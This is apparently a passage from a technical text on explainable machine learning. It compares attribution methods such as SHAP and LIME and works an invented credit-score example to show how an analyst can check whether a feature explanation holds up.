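Comparing several explanation methods avoids the need for a deletion test. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered disagreement between explanations in their daily work. Two explanations can select different top features, rank the same features differently, or give them opposite signs. Sarpong and Commey report that, across six methods and four tasks in this study, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

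Disagreement between methods shows that the choice of method matters, but not that either method has failed. For a model that ignores $x_2$, a marginal Shapley value of 0 and a conditional one of 0.45 can both be exact, because they measure different quantities. If two methods that should measure the same quantity disagree, however, at least one of them needs further checks.

Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods can share a flaw. If three methods each had a 20% chance of naming the wrong top feature, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. If a shared flaw caused all the errors, all three would be wrong 20% of the time. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots and marginal SHAP all combine feature values without regard to their dependence, so the same empty region of the data can distort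 all three. A model can also be trained to make its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training objective alongside accuracy, which reduces conflicts between explanations but provides no independent evidence that they are right.

### Checking one credit score

The following invented example uses a bank that scores applicants on their income and their credit-card limit. Incomes average €40,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000, and limits average €4,000 with a standard deviation of €1,000. Both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are income and limit in standard deviations from their averages, the model is

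$$\text{score} = 600 + 40z_1 - 30(z_1 - z_2)^2$$

The last term subtracts points when income and limit don't match. The bank approves applicants who score 590 or more, and the average score is 594. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a limit of €3,500 gets 552.5. Marginal SHAP, with all applicants as background data, attributes −52 points to her income and +10.5 to her limit, so the limit seems to have helped her. An analyst who doesn't know the formula could check this explanation as follows.

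The analyst should first write down the question, because "did her limit help?" has several meanings. Compared with the average limit of €4,000, hers raises her score by 22.5 points. Compared with the limits of other people who earn €30,000, it lowers her score by 1.5 points. If the question is whether a different limit would get her approved, the answer is no, because even the best possible limit would raise her score only to 560. With the question written down, the analyst can notice when an explanation answers a different one, but this check can't detect errors in the calculation.

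The next check is how strongly the features depend on each other. Here income explains 81% of the variation in limits, which is a clear warning. Correlation can miss curved relationships, so with more features it is safer to use a flexible model to predict each one from all the others. Even strong dependence doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. For example, the same dependence would not affect the marginal Shapley values for the model $600 + 40z_1$.

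The analyst can then mix equal numbers of real and perturbed rows and train a classifier to tell them apart. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, it has found no difference, though a better classifier might. Here, a simple rule that labels a row as perturbed when $z_1$ and $z_2$ differ by more than 0.72 is right for 75% of rows when the perturbed rows have shuffled limits. When SHAP combines the applicant's income with limits from other rows, 58% of the resulting pairs have a larger gap than 95% of real applicants do.

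For images, Picard and colleagues' measure, the distance to the nearest training example, can serve the same purpose. Neither check shows how the model responds to unusual inputs, so it's worth also comparing its outputs for real and altered inputs. The model's outputs average 594 points for real applicants and 540 for shuffled ones, a sign that it treats them differently.

An analyst who also uses LIME can check the fit of its surrogate to see whether a straight line is a reasonable summary. The table gives results without bins, using samples drawn around the average applicant, which is LIME's default. Coefficients are in points per standard deviation.

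| Kernel width | Income | Limit | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68 | −28 | 0.93 |
| 1.06 (default for two columns) | 54 | −14 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 43 | −3 | 0.22 |

The low fit at the default width shows that the coefficients leave out much of the model's behaviour on LIME's samples. But those samples don't reflect the dependence between income and limit. Among real applicants, a straight line in income alone explains 96% of the variation in scores. Users should therefore also calculate the fit on real rows, if there are enough of them near the applicant. $R^2$ could also be high on LIME's samples but low on real rows.

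Repeating the calculation with new random seeds measures only the sampling error. With 100 background rows, the limit's SHAP value has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across runs, so nearly every run gives a positive value. An analyst who ran only this check would probably accept that the limit helped.

A stability check needs to vary the method's settings as well as its random seeds. LIME's coefficient for the limit keeps its sign across the kernel widths above, but its size falls by a factor of about ten. Changing the background data affects SHAP more than changing the width affects LIME.

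| Background data | Income | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −52 | +10.5 |
| A branch where both features average one standard deviation higher | −107 | +25.5 |
| Applicants who earn €30,000 | 0 | −1.5 |

With the last background, the apparent benefit of the limit disappears. That benefit came from comparing her with people who earn €30,000 but have limits drawn from the whole population. Only about 2% of applicants with her income have a limit of €4,000 or more. Trying several backgrounds can reveal a hidden comparison like this one, but it doesn't show which comparison the applicant cares about. The results might also agree only because every background contains the same unrealistic combinations.

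A final check is to run the method on the same data with a model for which the correct explanation is known. The model $600 + 40z_1$ does not use the limit, and marginal SHAP correctly gives the limit a score of zero, but conditional Shapley values give it −9. Conditional Shapley values give the limit −9.6 for the bank's actual model, so almost all of that score reflects the limit's correlation with income rather than the model's use of the limit.

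This check can expose software errors, unsuitable settings and misread definitions. But marginal SHAP passes it here only because the test model contains no mismatch term. The test model should include whatever the analyst suspects in the real one, such as interactions, steps or odd behaviour in regions without data. Even then, a method that passes could fail on something nobody thought to include.

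### Reporting checklists and explanation cards

Readers of a finished explanation usually don't see these checks. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, based on five choices that define an attribution method. Three are relevant here, namely the value function, the reference and the perturbation distribution. The other two, the path and the conservation rule, mainly concern methods that use a network's derivatives or internal layers.

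For the credit score, an expert who read the completed checklist would learn that SHAP drew the limits without regard to income and used all applicants as its reference. The expert would still need the checking procedure to find out that another reference reverses the sign. The checklist also lets someone else repeat the calculation.

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards for the people affected by a decision. The provider of the explanation has to work out what a user may conclude from it and say so in ordinary language. Their loan example explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice stays valid with higher savings as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing makes no difference, but a change of job might.

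These statements cover assumptions that applicants would otherwise make without noticing. One is monotonicity, the assumption that exceeding the suggested change does no harm. Another is stability, the assumption that the advice still works if other features change slightly in the meantime.

The bank's applicant would need such a card. If her limit stays at €3,500, an income of €40,000 raises her score to 592.5, which is enough for approval. But at that limit she is approved only at incomes between about €38,300 and €45,000. Above €45,000, the mismatch with her limit lowers her score by more than the extra income raises it. If her limit rises by €100 for every additional €1,000 of income, she is approved at any income above about €39,400. The SHAP values of −52 and +10.5 don't show any of this, and neither would a complete list of the settings that produced them.

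Writing the card requires access to the model, and if the model is large and has many features, there may be no simple region in which the advice holds. The bank also has to examine unusual combinations that the earlier checks flagged as unrealistic. Few current applicants earn €50,000 with a limit of €3,500, but this applicant could if she gets a raise before her card company reviews her limit.
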